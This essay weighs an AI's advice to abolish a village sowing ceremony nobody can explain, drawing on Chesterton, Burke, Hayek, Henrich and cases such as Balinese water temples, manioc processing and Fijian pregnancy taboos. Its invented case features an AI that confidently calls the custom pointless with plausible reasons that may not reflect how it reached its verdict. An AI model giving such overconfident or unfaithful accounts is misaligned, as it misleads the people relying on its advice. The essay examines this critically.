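# When an AI Advises Abolishing a Custom Nobody Can Explain

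## What is being weighed when an AI calls a custom pointless?

A custom is a practice that people follow because others in their group do so or expect it. Examples include greetings, food taboos, mourning periods and sowing days. Written rules, such as laws and regulations, differ because somebody drafted them and usually left a record. Many customs have outlasted anyone's memory of what they are for, and people have disagreed for centuries about what to do with them. People can now also ask an AI system, which will usually give an answer with reasons in a few seconds, but that answer is hard to check too. Someone deciding whether to keep an old custom may therefore have to choose between the custom and the AI's advice when nobody can fully explain either.

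In an invented case, no family in a farming village may sow until the elders have held a night ceremony on the ridge above the fields. The elders pick the date, which changes from year to year. When younger villagers ask why they have to wait, the elders say their parents did it this way. Some families think they lose part of the season by waiting. The village council describes the custom to an AI and asks whether to drop it. The AI replies that the ceremony does nothing for the harvest, that it is probably left over from an older religion, and that the council can safely abolish it.

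Both the ceremony and the AI's reply are opaque, in that the people who have to rely on them cannot see the real reasons behind them. This is obvious with the ceremony, since nobody offers a reason beyond habit. It is easier to miss with the reply, because the AI gives good-sounding reasons that may not be what produced its verdict.

The AI here is a large language model, a type of neural network. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing from the internet, books and computer code. They then train it to answer questions, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Its answers to the council about the ceremony therefore draw on what people have written about similar ceremonies, plus whatever the council types in or the model finds online.

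The council wants to know whether the ceremony has a function. A custom's function is what it does for the people who live under it, whether or not anyone intended that or knows about it. A custom is functional if people would lose something that matters when it was removed, and idle if they wouldn't.

### What Chesterton's fence does and does not forbid

Arguments about unexplained customs often start from a passage in G. K. Chesterton's essay "The Drift from Domesticity", published in his 1929 book *The Thing*. The English writer imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to "Go away and think", and says that if he comes back able to explain its use, "I may allow you to destroy it." People now call this rule Chesterton's fence. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, defines it as the principle that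 reformers should wait until they understand the reasoning behind the current arrangement before changing it.

Chesterton's argument for the rule is that a fence is evidence of a purpose. Someone built it deliberately, thinking it would be good for somebody. If it looks completely meaningless to a passer-by, the most likely explanation is that the passer-by has missed something.

Chesterton's argument leaves room for abolition. He writes that someone who knows how an institution arose may find that its purposes were bad, that they have since become bad, or that the institution no longer serves them. Any of these would justify removing it. He even uses rule-breakers as models. In his view, Joan of Arc was the person most justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them, and a duchess who wants to play leapfrog should first work out what principle she is violating and then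 play. Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton’s Fence* describes the rule as an argument against "hasty abolition" and complains about people who use it to defend the regulatory state.

But the rule does not cover the reformer who thinks hard for years and still cannot see the fence's use. Read literally, it would keep the fence up forever. Chesterton seems to accept this, since he says later in the essay that people who do not see the use of the family "had much better preserve it".

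If an AI's verdict is only "the ceremony does nothing," the AI is in the position of Chesterton's hasty reformer. But a language model can also write a plausible history of almost any ceremony on request, with an origin and a purpose that has since lapsed. That history would meet the wording of Chesterton's test, and the council would still not know whether it was true.

### Forgotten reasons, and reasons nobody ever had

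Sometimes a practice had a good reason that people later forgot. *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish* (Burget, 2022) compares Chesterton's fence with a chapter of Primo Levi's *The Periodic Table*, which a commenter on the post quotes at length. Levi, an Italian writer who worked as an industrial chemist, had found a recipe book from about 1942 that told varnish makers to add two slices of onion to boiling linseed oil, without explaining why. In 1949 he asked his predecessor, who had fifty years in the trade. His predecessor explained that before varnish makers had thermometers, they dipped a slice of onion in the oil and knew the oil was ready when the onion began to fry.

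Levi's other example is worse for defenders of old recipes. A younger chemist, Bruni, noticed that his factory's anti-rust paint contained ammonium chloride, which is more likely to corrode iron than to protect it. The veterans told him that it "had always been in it" and that he should leave it alone, because one never knows. Levi himself had added it years earlier to rescue some paint spoiled by a faulty ingredient. That ingredient was no longer on the market and Levi's report had disappeared, but the factory was still adding the salt to twenty or thirty tons of paint a month.

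The commenter who supplies the chapter reads it as a case against Chesterton, arguing that such leftovers waste material and get in the way of improvements, and that when no history turns up, people should take the ingredient out and see what happens. Another commenter replies that the onion example follows Chesterton's rule, since Levi found the onion's use and could then drop it with confidence. That seems right about the onion, but the ammonium chloride is a better case for the critic, because Bruni asked everyone he could without finding an explanation. A paint factory can also test one batch without the salt. Such a test is much harder for a village, because a single harvest depends on the weather as well as on anything the elders did.

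Finding the original reason does not always settle the matter either. The blog post *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023) describes a bathroom renovation in which an upright timber stood in the way. The owner could tell that it had been part of a partition for a closet nobody needed any more. But after other, badly planned changes to the house, the timber had come to help hold up the second floor, so relying on its history would have led the owner to the wrong decision. Customs can pick up new functions in the same way. What the ceremony does now matters to the council, and that may have little to do with why it began.

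Many customs may have no original reason to find. Unlike a fence, which someone built, a custom can take shape over generations through cultural selection, the process by which some practices spread and others die out because of what happens to the people who follow them. Edmund Burke and Friedrich Hayek, the best-known defenders of tradition, relied heavily on the idea that customs can hold more than anyone designed into them. Chesterton's line about some person having some reason does not apply to such a custom, and his own essay runs into this problem. It defends the household, which he calls older than all of humanity's records, and he cannot say who set it up or why. He argues instead from what it does today, saying that parents do for love the work that an army of paid officials would do worse. This is reasonable, but it is not the historical inquiry he demands from the reformer.

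In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) ran an experiment that offers one explanation of how a useful practice can last for generations without its reason. They had 1,093 people play an online fishing game in twelve separate groups, each with six "generations" of players. Each player chose baits over twelve turns, and each bait caught one kind of fish nine times in ten. Some fish were worth more than others, but the players got no reliable sign of which. Each player then left written advice for the next generation. Without telling the players, the researchers passed on advice more often when its writer had picked the right baits.

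In half of the groups, the baits worked the same way throughout. By the last generation, 95.5% of these groups' messages named a bait to use, and only 23.6% mentioned a fish to aim for. In the other groups, the baits switched which fish they caught between generations, and 78.7% of the final messages mentioned fish. Groups whose baits stayed the same therefore mostly passed on what to do without the reason. Because the researchers wrote the first messages knowing which bait was best, the experiment shows that useful advice can survive without its reason, but not that it can arise without one.

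A missing reason is weaker evidence that a custom has lost its purpose than it looks, at least where conditions have stayed the same. In the stable groups, the reason mostly dropped out of the advice while the bait still worked. Still, people might be expected to teach a custom's purpose for as long as it served one, since that gives children a motive to learn it. This argument probably has some force, and Levi's factory fits it.

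A missing reason is more worrying where conditions have changed. O'Madagain and Tomasello, in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2021), point out that people who copy a technique without understanding it may do well until the situation changes, and then have no idea how to adjust. The council could therefore investigate whether the climate, the crops or the seed have changed since the elders' parents were young.

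Customs that people cannot explain at all are also rarer than one might think. In rural Cambodia, according to *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*, women who avoided certain foods around childbirth gave the mother's health as the reason for 69% of the avoidances, the baby's health for 21%, and tradition for 4%. The reason people give may be wrong, but a custom can still serve a purpose even if outsiders find the reason absurd. Some fishing communities in Madagascar link eating dolphin or moray eel in pregnancy with witchcraft, and *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* suggests that such taboos may protect mothers and children from real physical dangers, though this is still a hypothesis. An AI that refutes the reason people give for a custom has not yet addressed the custom's function.

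### Three verdicts that sound alike

The AI's reply to the council ran together three different claims: "I found no function", "there is no function" and "you should abolish it".

An AI's report that it "found no function" for a custom implies that it searched for one, and the report is useful only if it includes some account of where the AI looked. A model that answers from memory may not have looked anywhere in particular.

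"There is no function" is a claim about the village, and a failed search supports it only if there are good grounds for thinking the search would have found a function if there was one. A planting custom in the Andes shows how this can fail. In June, farmers there look at the Pleiades, a star cluster, and if the stars look dim, they expect poor rains and put off planting their potatoes. In a Columbia University (2000) press release, the anthropologist Benjamin Orlove summed up their reasoning as big, bright Pleiades, big rain, big harvest, and called the method "surprisingly accurate". Orlove and two climate scientists compared it with satellite data. UC Davis' *Andean Farmers Accurately Time Rains, Planting, By The Stars* reports that they found thin clouds, which dim the stars, to be more common in El Niño years, when the rains are also poorer. Scientists already knew that El Niño reduces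 rainfall in the Andes, but according to NASA Earthdata's *Stars Clouds Crops*, nobody had connected it with the look of the Pleiades until then. Anyone who searched the scientific literature a few years earlier could have honestly reported finding no function, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Suppose that before asking, the council thinks there is a 30% chance that its ceremony is functional. Let *m* be the AI's miss rate, meaning how often it calls a custom pointless when the custom is in fact functional, and suppose for simplicity that it never invents a function for an idle one. Once the AI has reported finding nothing, the chance that the ceremony is functional is

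0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7).

If the AI misses one functional custom in ten, the chance that a custom it calls pointless has a function is about 4%, and the council can be fairly relaxed. If it misses half of them, the chance is about 18%. If it misses nine in ten, the chance is about 28%, barely below the 30% we started with, so the council has learned almost nothing by asking. The 30% is made up, but the pattern holds for other starting points. The formula doesn't take into account how sure the AI sounds.

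An AI will probably miss some of the functions that customs serve. The review *Food taboos* notes that a taboo's consequences may take months, years or even generations to appear, and that researchers often cannot separate them from its immediate effects. Researchers and AIs alike can easily overlook a function that takes a generation to appear. An AI can also look for the wrong function. The AI told the council that the ceremony does nothing for the harvest, but it did not consider whether the elders' choice of date carries information about the weather, or whether the ceremony benefits the villagers in ways unrelated to crops.

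Advice to abolish a custom needs more support than facts about its function. Even if the ceremony has no function, the council needs a reason to end it rather than leave it alone, such as the weeks of growing season that some families say they lose. The council also has to decide whose losses count and whether it has the right to choose for everyone. A custom can have a function and still not be worth keeping. For example, the wait might serve a function for the elders' relatives by letting them hire the village's only tractor first, and the other families could reasonably want to end it.

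The council could also make the ceremony voluntary, so that families sow when they like and anyone who still wants to climb the ridge can. Even if the AI's claim about the harvest is true, it gives the council no reason to choose a ban instead.

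## Why keep a practice that nobody can explain?

The elders can defend their ceremony in a way Chesterton never did, by saying that the village has kept it for generations and that a custom rarely lasts so long without being good for something, even if nobody ever knew what. Several thinkers have developed this defence, but they disagree about where the value of an old custom comes from. The disagreement matters because each account gives a reason to keep a different kind of custom.

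### Four accounts of what a custom can hold

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for rationalist reform, the attempt to remake institutions from stated principles and remove whatever nobody can justify by them. He argued that each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He defended prejudice, by which he meant any long-held opinion, and said that thoughtful people who looked for the wisdom hidden in such opinions usually found it.

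Burke also gave reasons for keeping old practices that apply even if the practices hold no hidden wisdom. A settled habit lets someone act at once in an emergency, when having to work out the right course might make them hesitate. And if people keep rewriting the rules, parents cannot know what to prepare their children for. These are reasons to keep even a custom that serves no other purpose, though probably weak ones when a village could drop it without disturbing anything else.

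Burke accepted some change. He supported the American Revolution, and he wrote that inheriting institutions leaves room to improve them. But he asked for "infinite caution" before abolishing an institution that has served society's common purposes tolerably well for ages. The council does not know whether its ceremony has ever served a purpose, so this warning applies only if the ceremony's age is itself a sign that it has.

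The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that a practice could hold knowledge nobody can write down. In *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott (1947) distinguished two sorts of knowledge, both of which he found in every human activity. Technical knowledge is what people can put into rules, such as the recipes in a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people pick it up by working alongside someone who already has it. It is close to what other writers call tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Oakeshott thought the rationalist's mistake was to deny that practical knowledge is knowledge at all.

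His argument could support letting the elders choose the date. They may be responding to the feel of the soil or the behaviour of birds without being able to say so, much as a doctor may recognise an illness before she can list the signs. It gives less support to the rule that nobody may sow before the ceremony, since following that rule takes no skill. The argument also applies only while someone still has the skill. If the last elder who could read the soil died fifty years ago and her successors have been guessing since, the village has lost that knowledge even though it keeps the custom.

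The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a custom could be useful even if nobody had ever known why. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he wrote that people may adopt a practice for some unrelated reason or by accident, and that it may then last because it helps their group prevail over others. His earlier book *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) had put more weight on imitation, with people copying the habits and institutions of those who succeed. Hayek agreed that people should give up beliefs shown to be false, but he thought it would be disastrous to give up every belief that had not been shown to be true.

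Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary anthropologist at Harvard, extended this kind of argument to the whole human species in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a broadly sympathetic review, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his claim that humans can live in so many habitats because of tools and institutions built up over generations, rather than because individuals are clever. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* adds that, in Henrich's account, our ancestors owed their survival more to faith than to reason. A central idea in the book is causal opacity, meaning that the people who follow a practice cannot see how it works. *How should people approach traditions?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching guide to Henrich's chapter on the subject, introduces the idea through the preparation of cassava, a starchy root. Henrich thinks people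 should copy opaque practices faithfully, because someone who skips the steps that look pointless may skip one that matters.

### How copying could produce a useful custom

Hayek and Henrich's argument can hold even if nobody ever understood the custom, but only under several conditions. In a valley of a hundred villages, for example, the villages must differ in when they sow, or there is nothing to select from. People must copy their parents or neighbours accurately enough that a rule is still recognisable a generation later. Villages with better harvests must attract more imitators, grow faster, or break up less often, and their sowing rule must be part of the reason their harvests are better. This must continue long enough, in a stable enough climate, for the better rule to spread.

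"Long enough" can be very long. Suppose that one village in the hundred starts with a better rule, and that in each generation the odds of finding that rule in a randomly chosen village grow by a factor of 1 + *s*, where *s* is the advantage the rule gives. After *t* generations the odds are

(1/99) × (1 + *s*)ᵗ.

The better rule reaches half the villages when the odds equal 1. With an advantage of 20%, this takes about 25 generations, or some 630 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 5%, it takes about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years. The rule spreads much faster if the villages compare harvests every autumn and copy the winners, because each year then counts as a generation. A sowing date might spread that way, but a custom whose effects show up only in people's grandchildren could not.

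The argument can fail at different steps, with different consequences. If the villages always had the same rule, its survival shows only that people can live with it. If people copy customs badly, they may keep the memorable part and lose the useful part. For example, the villagers may still spend the night on the ridge but have forgotten what the elders used to look at there.

If results have no influence on what people copy, customs still come and go, but the ones that remain are no better than the ones that vanished. Useless customs can also spread when people copy success without knowing its cause. A village with good soil may have large harvests, and its neighbours may then adopt its sowing date, songs and ceremony. The ceremony would spread through the valley even though it had helped no one. And if the climate changes, the surviving customs suit the old climate.

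Hayek thought that selection works properly only on voluntary rules. When people who break a rule face only their neighbours' disapproval, some will try something else, and the rest can see how it turns out. A law, by contrast, changes for everyone at once. He wrote that where nobody may deviate, only the decline of the whole nation can prove a rule harmful, and he accepted that a group can destroy itself by its moral beliefs. This weakens the elders' case. Their rule forbids every family to sow early, so the village may never have seen what happens to a family that does.

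### The wheel experiment

The fishing game described earlier did not show whether a useful practice can develop when nobody understands it. Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2019.

The experiment used a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. Each weight could sit in any of twelve positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings. The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start, and the best settings balanced the two. University students in France took part in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone except the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The students' pay depended partly on how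 well the next person did.

After the five attempts, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether both would be equally fast. The scores measured how well the student understood the wheel.

On the students' final attempts, the wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. That cut the descent from roughly 29 seconds to about 25. The students' understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. Guessing would give about 3.3.

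In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of how the wheel worked. These wheels improved at much the same rate. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both principles, and eighteen received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one principle did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial explanation can therefore stop people from noticing what it leaves out. If the AI tells the council that the ceremony is left over from an old religion, the villagers may pay less attention to what the elders do on the ridge.

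Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding. "Learners do not tinker at random," he said, pointing out that the students had avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects. Even the first students scored better than chance, which supports his objection. Derex and his colleagues also accept that good intuitions helped the students search in the right places. So the experiment shows that a device can improve while understanding stays the same, but not that people need no understanding at all.

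I would put more weight on a different limitation.

The students knew their goal and got an exact score as soon as the wheel reached the bottom. The villagers get one harvest a year, which also depends on rain, seed and pests, and they cannot know which results to watch because they do not agree on what the ceremony is for. The experiment guaranteed that people could clearly see the results of what they did, which is the most doubtful step in the village's case.

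### Bentham and Mill against custom

In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham criticized appeals to the wisdom of our ancestors. He argued that earlier generations had less experience than later ones, which can add their own experience to what they inherit. Hayek answered a similar complaint from Thomas Jefferson by saying that nobody has to think the ancestors were wise, because the results of many generations of trial and error may contain more experience than any one person has.

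Bentham's point is strong where people recorded what they learned, since their successors can read it and improve on it. It is weaker where a lesson survives only in what people do, because a village that abandons such a practice may lose the lesson too.

John Stuart Mill's objection is harder to answer. In *On Liberty* (1859), he described the despotism of custom as a constant obstacle to human advancement. He agreed that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us. But he argued that earlier people may have misread their experience, and that a custom that suits most people's circumstances may not suit yours. He also thought that someone who does something only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing.

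Hayek could accept much of this. He wanted people to be free to try other ways of living, and said he was arguing against any exclusive power to experiment, not against experiments. Oakeshott's position is harder to defend. He lists votes for women among the projects born of rationalism, along with H. G. Wells's World State and the revival of Gaelic. Anyone who thinks women should have the vote must conclude that rationalist reform is sometimes right, and Oakeshott's description of it gives no way to tell when.

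### Customs that last without helping their followers

Selection favours whatever people copy, and people may copy a custom that does them no good. If two taboos are equally useless, but one comes with a duty to teach it to every child and to shun anyone who doubts it, that one will probably last longer.

Defenders of tradition can reply that groups with too many such burdens will lose out to other groups. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) argue that selection can act on whole groups if they differ in ways they pass on, and that culture provides such differences. But a group can do well at its members' expense. A custom of sending young men to raid the neighbours might win a village more land and still leave most of its families worse off.

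Powerful people can also keep a custom going because it suits them. Mill made this argument about the legal subordination of women in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He granted that a widespread practice is some evidence that it is useful, if people adopted it after trying the alternatives. But he argued that no society had tried equality between the sexes and then rejected it. In his view, men first held power over women because they were physically stronger, and the law later turned that power into a right.

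Hayek conceded part of this. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he recognised that law that nobody designed may come to favour a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only workable remedy. This somewhat weakens his case for tradition, which rests on how little people can know about the effects of their rules, because reformers who act on the concession have to work out whom an old rule serves.

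Useless customs can last even without an elite. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled groups whose members can punish one another. If members punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish, and the penalties are large enough, the rule can be stable whatever it requires, even if following it leaves everyone worse off.

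Suppose waiting for the ceremony costs each family $40 worth of crops, but a family that sows early loses help worth $5 from each of twenty neighbours. Breaking the rule then saves $40 and costs $100, so nobody breaks it. A neighbour who kept helping the offenders would lose the others' help too. The village could keep the ceremony for centuries even if every family privately thought it pointless. A council could help by releasing all the families at once, since no family could afford to stop alone.

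One reply is that punishment should be fairly rare, because people who follow a rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) raise this problem, but in their model even a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment.

Punishment can also support the case for tradition in one way. It makes people within a village behave alike, which preserves the differences between villages, and competition between villages could then weed out the worst customs. But this takes many villages and, by the arithmetic above, possibly many centuries.

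### When long survival is good evidence

The age of a custom is evidence that it has a function only if customs without a function die out faster than customs with one. Suppose the council gives its ceremony a 30% chance of having a function before learning how old it is. Suppose also that a custom with a function has a 98% chance of surviving each generation. The table shows the chance that the ceremony has a function once the council learns its age. All the numbers are invented.

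| Chance that an idle custom survives each generation | Ceremony is 10 generations old | Ceremony is 20 generations old |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 97% | 32% | 34% |
| 98% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row, customs with no function are as likely to survive as those with one, so the council can't tell from the ceremony's age whether it has a function.

Customs that do nothing for people should die out fastest when they are burdensome and people are free to drop them. A greeting takes so little effort that it could last indefinitely without a function. But if families gave up weeks of the growing season every year for a custom, when nobody would mind if they stopped, it was probably doing something for them, even if it only gave them a night they enjoyed. The evidence that a custom is useful is stronger if the people who bear the burden decide whether to keep it and can see how neighbours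 without it are getting on. It is stronger still if several communities developed the same practice without copying each other.

A custom's age should also count only from the last big change in conditions. If the village switched to a new crop thirty years ago, the ceremony has a record of about one generation with that crop, even if the ceremony is five hundred years old.

The village's ceremony may well be expensive, but its long survival is weak evidence that it has a function, because no family is free to ignore it. The council could get better evidence by asking whether any neighbouring village has dropped a similar ceremony, and how that village's harvests went afterwards. It could also ask the elders whether families who sowed early in the past lost their crops or only their neighbours' help.

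## How often have unexplained customs proved useful, useless or harmful?

The council has one ceremony and no record of what happened to villages that dropped theirs. Some real customs are better documented. Defenders of tradition often cite the water temples of Bali, the Amazonian way of preparing manioc, and the foods that pregnant women avoid in Fiji. Reformers often cite foot-binding in China. All four cases are less clear-cut than the people who cite them tend to admit.

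### Water temples in Bali

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraced hillsides irrigated by rivers and springs. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak. According to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, the subaks belong to larger networks in which local temples are subordinate to regional ones, so farmers along a river can plan together. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe the Manuaba weir, a dam that supplies water to ten subaks covering 350 hectares in total. Once a year, the subaks' representatives meet at a temple and decide who will plant when. The temples also honour farming deities and the Goddess of the Lake.

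The planting calendar has to limit both water shortages and pests. The river may run short if everyone plants together, because dry fields need the most water at the start of a crop. But staggered planting means rats, insects and plant diseases always have another growing field to move to. Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that after a shared harvest, the pests die because they have nothing to eat for a long time. Lansing and Miller put pest losses at about 1% when farmers harvest together and at 50% or more when they crop continually.

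They reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream and one downstream, who each choose between two planting dates. A full harvest counts as 1. If both choose the same date, the upstream farmer gets 1 and the downstream farmer, who is short of water, gets 1 − δ. If they choose different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer gets 1 − ρ. The upstream farmer always prefers to plant on the same date. The downstream farmer agrees only if he would lose no more to the water shortage (δ) than to pests (ρ).

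Suppose a full harvest is 100 sacks, and the downstream farmer loses 30 to the water shortage when both farmers plant at the same time. If planting at different times would let pests take 50 sacks from each field, he prefers to plant at the same time and get 70. If pests would take only 20, he does better by planting separately and getting 80, even though the two farmers would then harvest 160 sacks between them instead of 170. The upstream farmer can give him a reason to plant at the same time by giving up enough water that each loses 15 sacks and both get 85. Neither date is better than the other, so the farmers only need someone to name one, and a temple can do that without any power to punish.

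In the 1970s the government bypassed the temples. It wanted farmers to grow the Green Revolution's high-yielding rice, and it legally required them to plant two or three crops a year, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. District offices soon reported chaos in the water schedules and an explosion of pests. Planners brought in a rice that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it. They then brought in one that resisted the virus, but a fungus attacked that. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop.

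Officials had dismissed the temples as a "rice cult". According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing tried to tell them that the rituals managed the ecology, but they carried on with their plan. By the mid-1980s they were starting to accept that he had a point.

This story doesn't prove that the temples worked, though people often tell it that way, because the government had changed almost everything at once. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* points out that the programme also required new seed and intensive use of fertilisers and pesticides. Pesticides kill the insects that eat pests as well as the pests themselves. The lost harvests show that the whole package failed, but not how much of the damage came from losing the temples.

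In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer model of 172 subaks on two rivers. It calculated the flow of water, the growth of the rice and the spread of pests. The simulated subaks started with random planting dates. At the end of each year, every subak copied the schedule of whichever of its four closest neighbours had the best harvest, if that harvest was better than its own. Within ten simulated years, the subaks had settled into blocks that planted together, much like the blocks that the real temples organise. All the subaks then had nearly the same yield, and the average was higher than any of them had achieved before. When the modellers made pests less damaging, the large blocks disappeared. For two real harvests in 1989, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was about 0.90.

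This is good evidence that the temples' schedule suits the land, and it shows that farmers could have arrived at it by copying their neighbours, without anyone designing it. But the simulated subaks organise themselves only under some assumptions about how pests behave and how farmers decide. The model also can't show that the real schedule came about this way.

Lansing's critics dispute both his history and his account of pest control. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) objects to his picture of democratic subaks that ran irrigation without lords or rulers, and notes that other scholars question whether the temples were meant to control pests at all. Poffenberger and Zurbuchen, who studied Balinese farming in the 1970s, wrote that farmers traditionally kept insects down by staggering their planting, which is the opposite of Lansing's account. Lansing has replied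 that his surveys in the 1990s found fewer pests of every kind where subaks left their fields empty at the same time. He also argues that some of the contrary evidence comes from test plots only ten metres square, which are far too small to starve an insect that can fly to the next field.

Whether the calendar controlled pests matters more than whether anyone meant it to. The lords' role also matters more, because if they set the calendar to make taxes easier to collect, its long survival is weaker evidence that it helped farmers.

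The farmers seem to have understood much of this. In 1998 Lansing's team asked 150 of them whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Among subaks that shared a stream, upstream farmers mostly worried about pests and downstream farmers about water, as the model would suggest. Videotapes of meetings between subaks show that upstream leaders were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests. The people who used the calendar therefore understood it much better than the planners, who saw only a ritual.

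The traditional system could also be improved. *Adaptive irrigation management by Balinese farmers reduces greenhouse gas emissions* (Lansing, Kremer and colleagues) describes a follow-up study in 2023 in which farmers, working through the subaks, got higher yields by watering their fields intermittently than by keeping them evenly flooded.

### Bitter manioc

Henrich's favourite example in support of copying steps that look pointless is manioc, or cassava. Some kinds contain enough cyanide to poison people. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon mainly grow these kinds although safer ones are available, possibly because the poisonous ones yield more reliably.

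Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for about two days, then bake them into bread. By Henrich's account, the process takes about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage until almost none remained.

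The dispute is about the two days of standing. Everyone agrees that the earlier steps are useful and that people can see why, because badly processed manioc tastes bitter and makes people violently ill. By the time the standing starts, most of the poison has gone, and what remains would cause goitre (a swollen neck) or nerve damage only years later. Henrich argues that nobody could have connected such illnesses with skipping the wait, especially in a community where everyone waited and hardly anyone fell ill. He concludes that people kept the step because they trusted tradition over their own judgement.

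Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler reason for leaving the dough overnight, which is that the bread tastes better. When they emailed Dufour to ask whether the wait changed the taste, she replied that fermentation gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman's bread had turned out. The wait also takes no effort. Someone who waits because it improves the bread is hardly acting on blind faith.

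Mercier and Morin admit that this isn't conclusive, since the Tukanoans may like the sour, fermented bread only because they grew up with it. They propose giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. If those people also preferred the fermented bread, taste could explain why the custom began as well as why it lasted.

Even if they are right, the custom does something its followers don't know about. People may wait for the flavour, but the wait also protects their nerves. This would make the custom easier to break by accident. If an adviser asked the women why they waited, they would truthfully say it was for the taste, and the adviser might suggest a souring agent that gives the same taste in an hour but leaves cyanide in the bread.

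Skipping the whole process causes harm much faster. A commenter on Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. People there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all of theirs, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Mercier replies that this looks like the sudden kind of poisoning, which people can learn to avoid from experience. That is fair, but none of these farmers seem to have had that experience, because the rule had worked so well that nobody remembered the danger.

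### Food taboos in Fiji

The Fijian study has the best numbers of the four. For *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) worked in three villages on Yasawa Island, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which microscopic algae produce. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predators tend to carry the most. Poisoning causes diarrhoea and tingling, sometimes for months, and occasionally kills. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

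The researchers asked women which of 17 foods were taboo in pregnancy. More than 87% named each of five sea creatures that can be toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. About 13% to 37% named octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, meat from land animals, and spices. Hardly anyone named the other seven foods, which included yams, fruit and manioc.

The team then took detailed histories from 75 women covering 269 pregnancies. A woman's yearly chance of fish poisoning was 7.0% when she was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. Many women can't bear the smell of fish in the first three months of pregnancy, which alone might explain the drop in pregnancy, so the researchers also looked only at the last 28 weeks. The yearly rate was then a little under 5%, still about 30% lower than when women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding.

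The women spent an average of 2.7 years of their lives pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference in rates, they prevented about

2.7 × (0.070 − 0.043) + 4.7 × (0.070 − 0.027) ≈ 0.27

poisonings per woman, or roughly one for every four women. That is a real benefit, though it would be very hard for anyone in a village of 100 to 250 people to notice.

Henrich and Henrich are cautious about concluding that the taboos caused the lower rate of fish poisoning. Almost every woman followed the main taboos, so the study had no comparison group of women who broke them. Women may also have changed their diets in other ways while pregnant or nursing, and the figures depend on their memories. However, women reported craving fish while breastfeeding and needed more food, which should have raised the rate.

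Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned anything about the taboos from direct experience. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter had learned from women whom the village respects for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. This fits the account of cultural selection in which people copy those who seem to know best.

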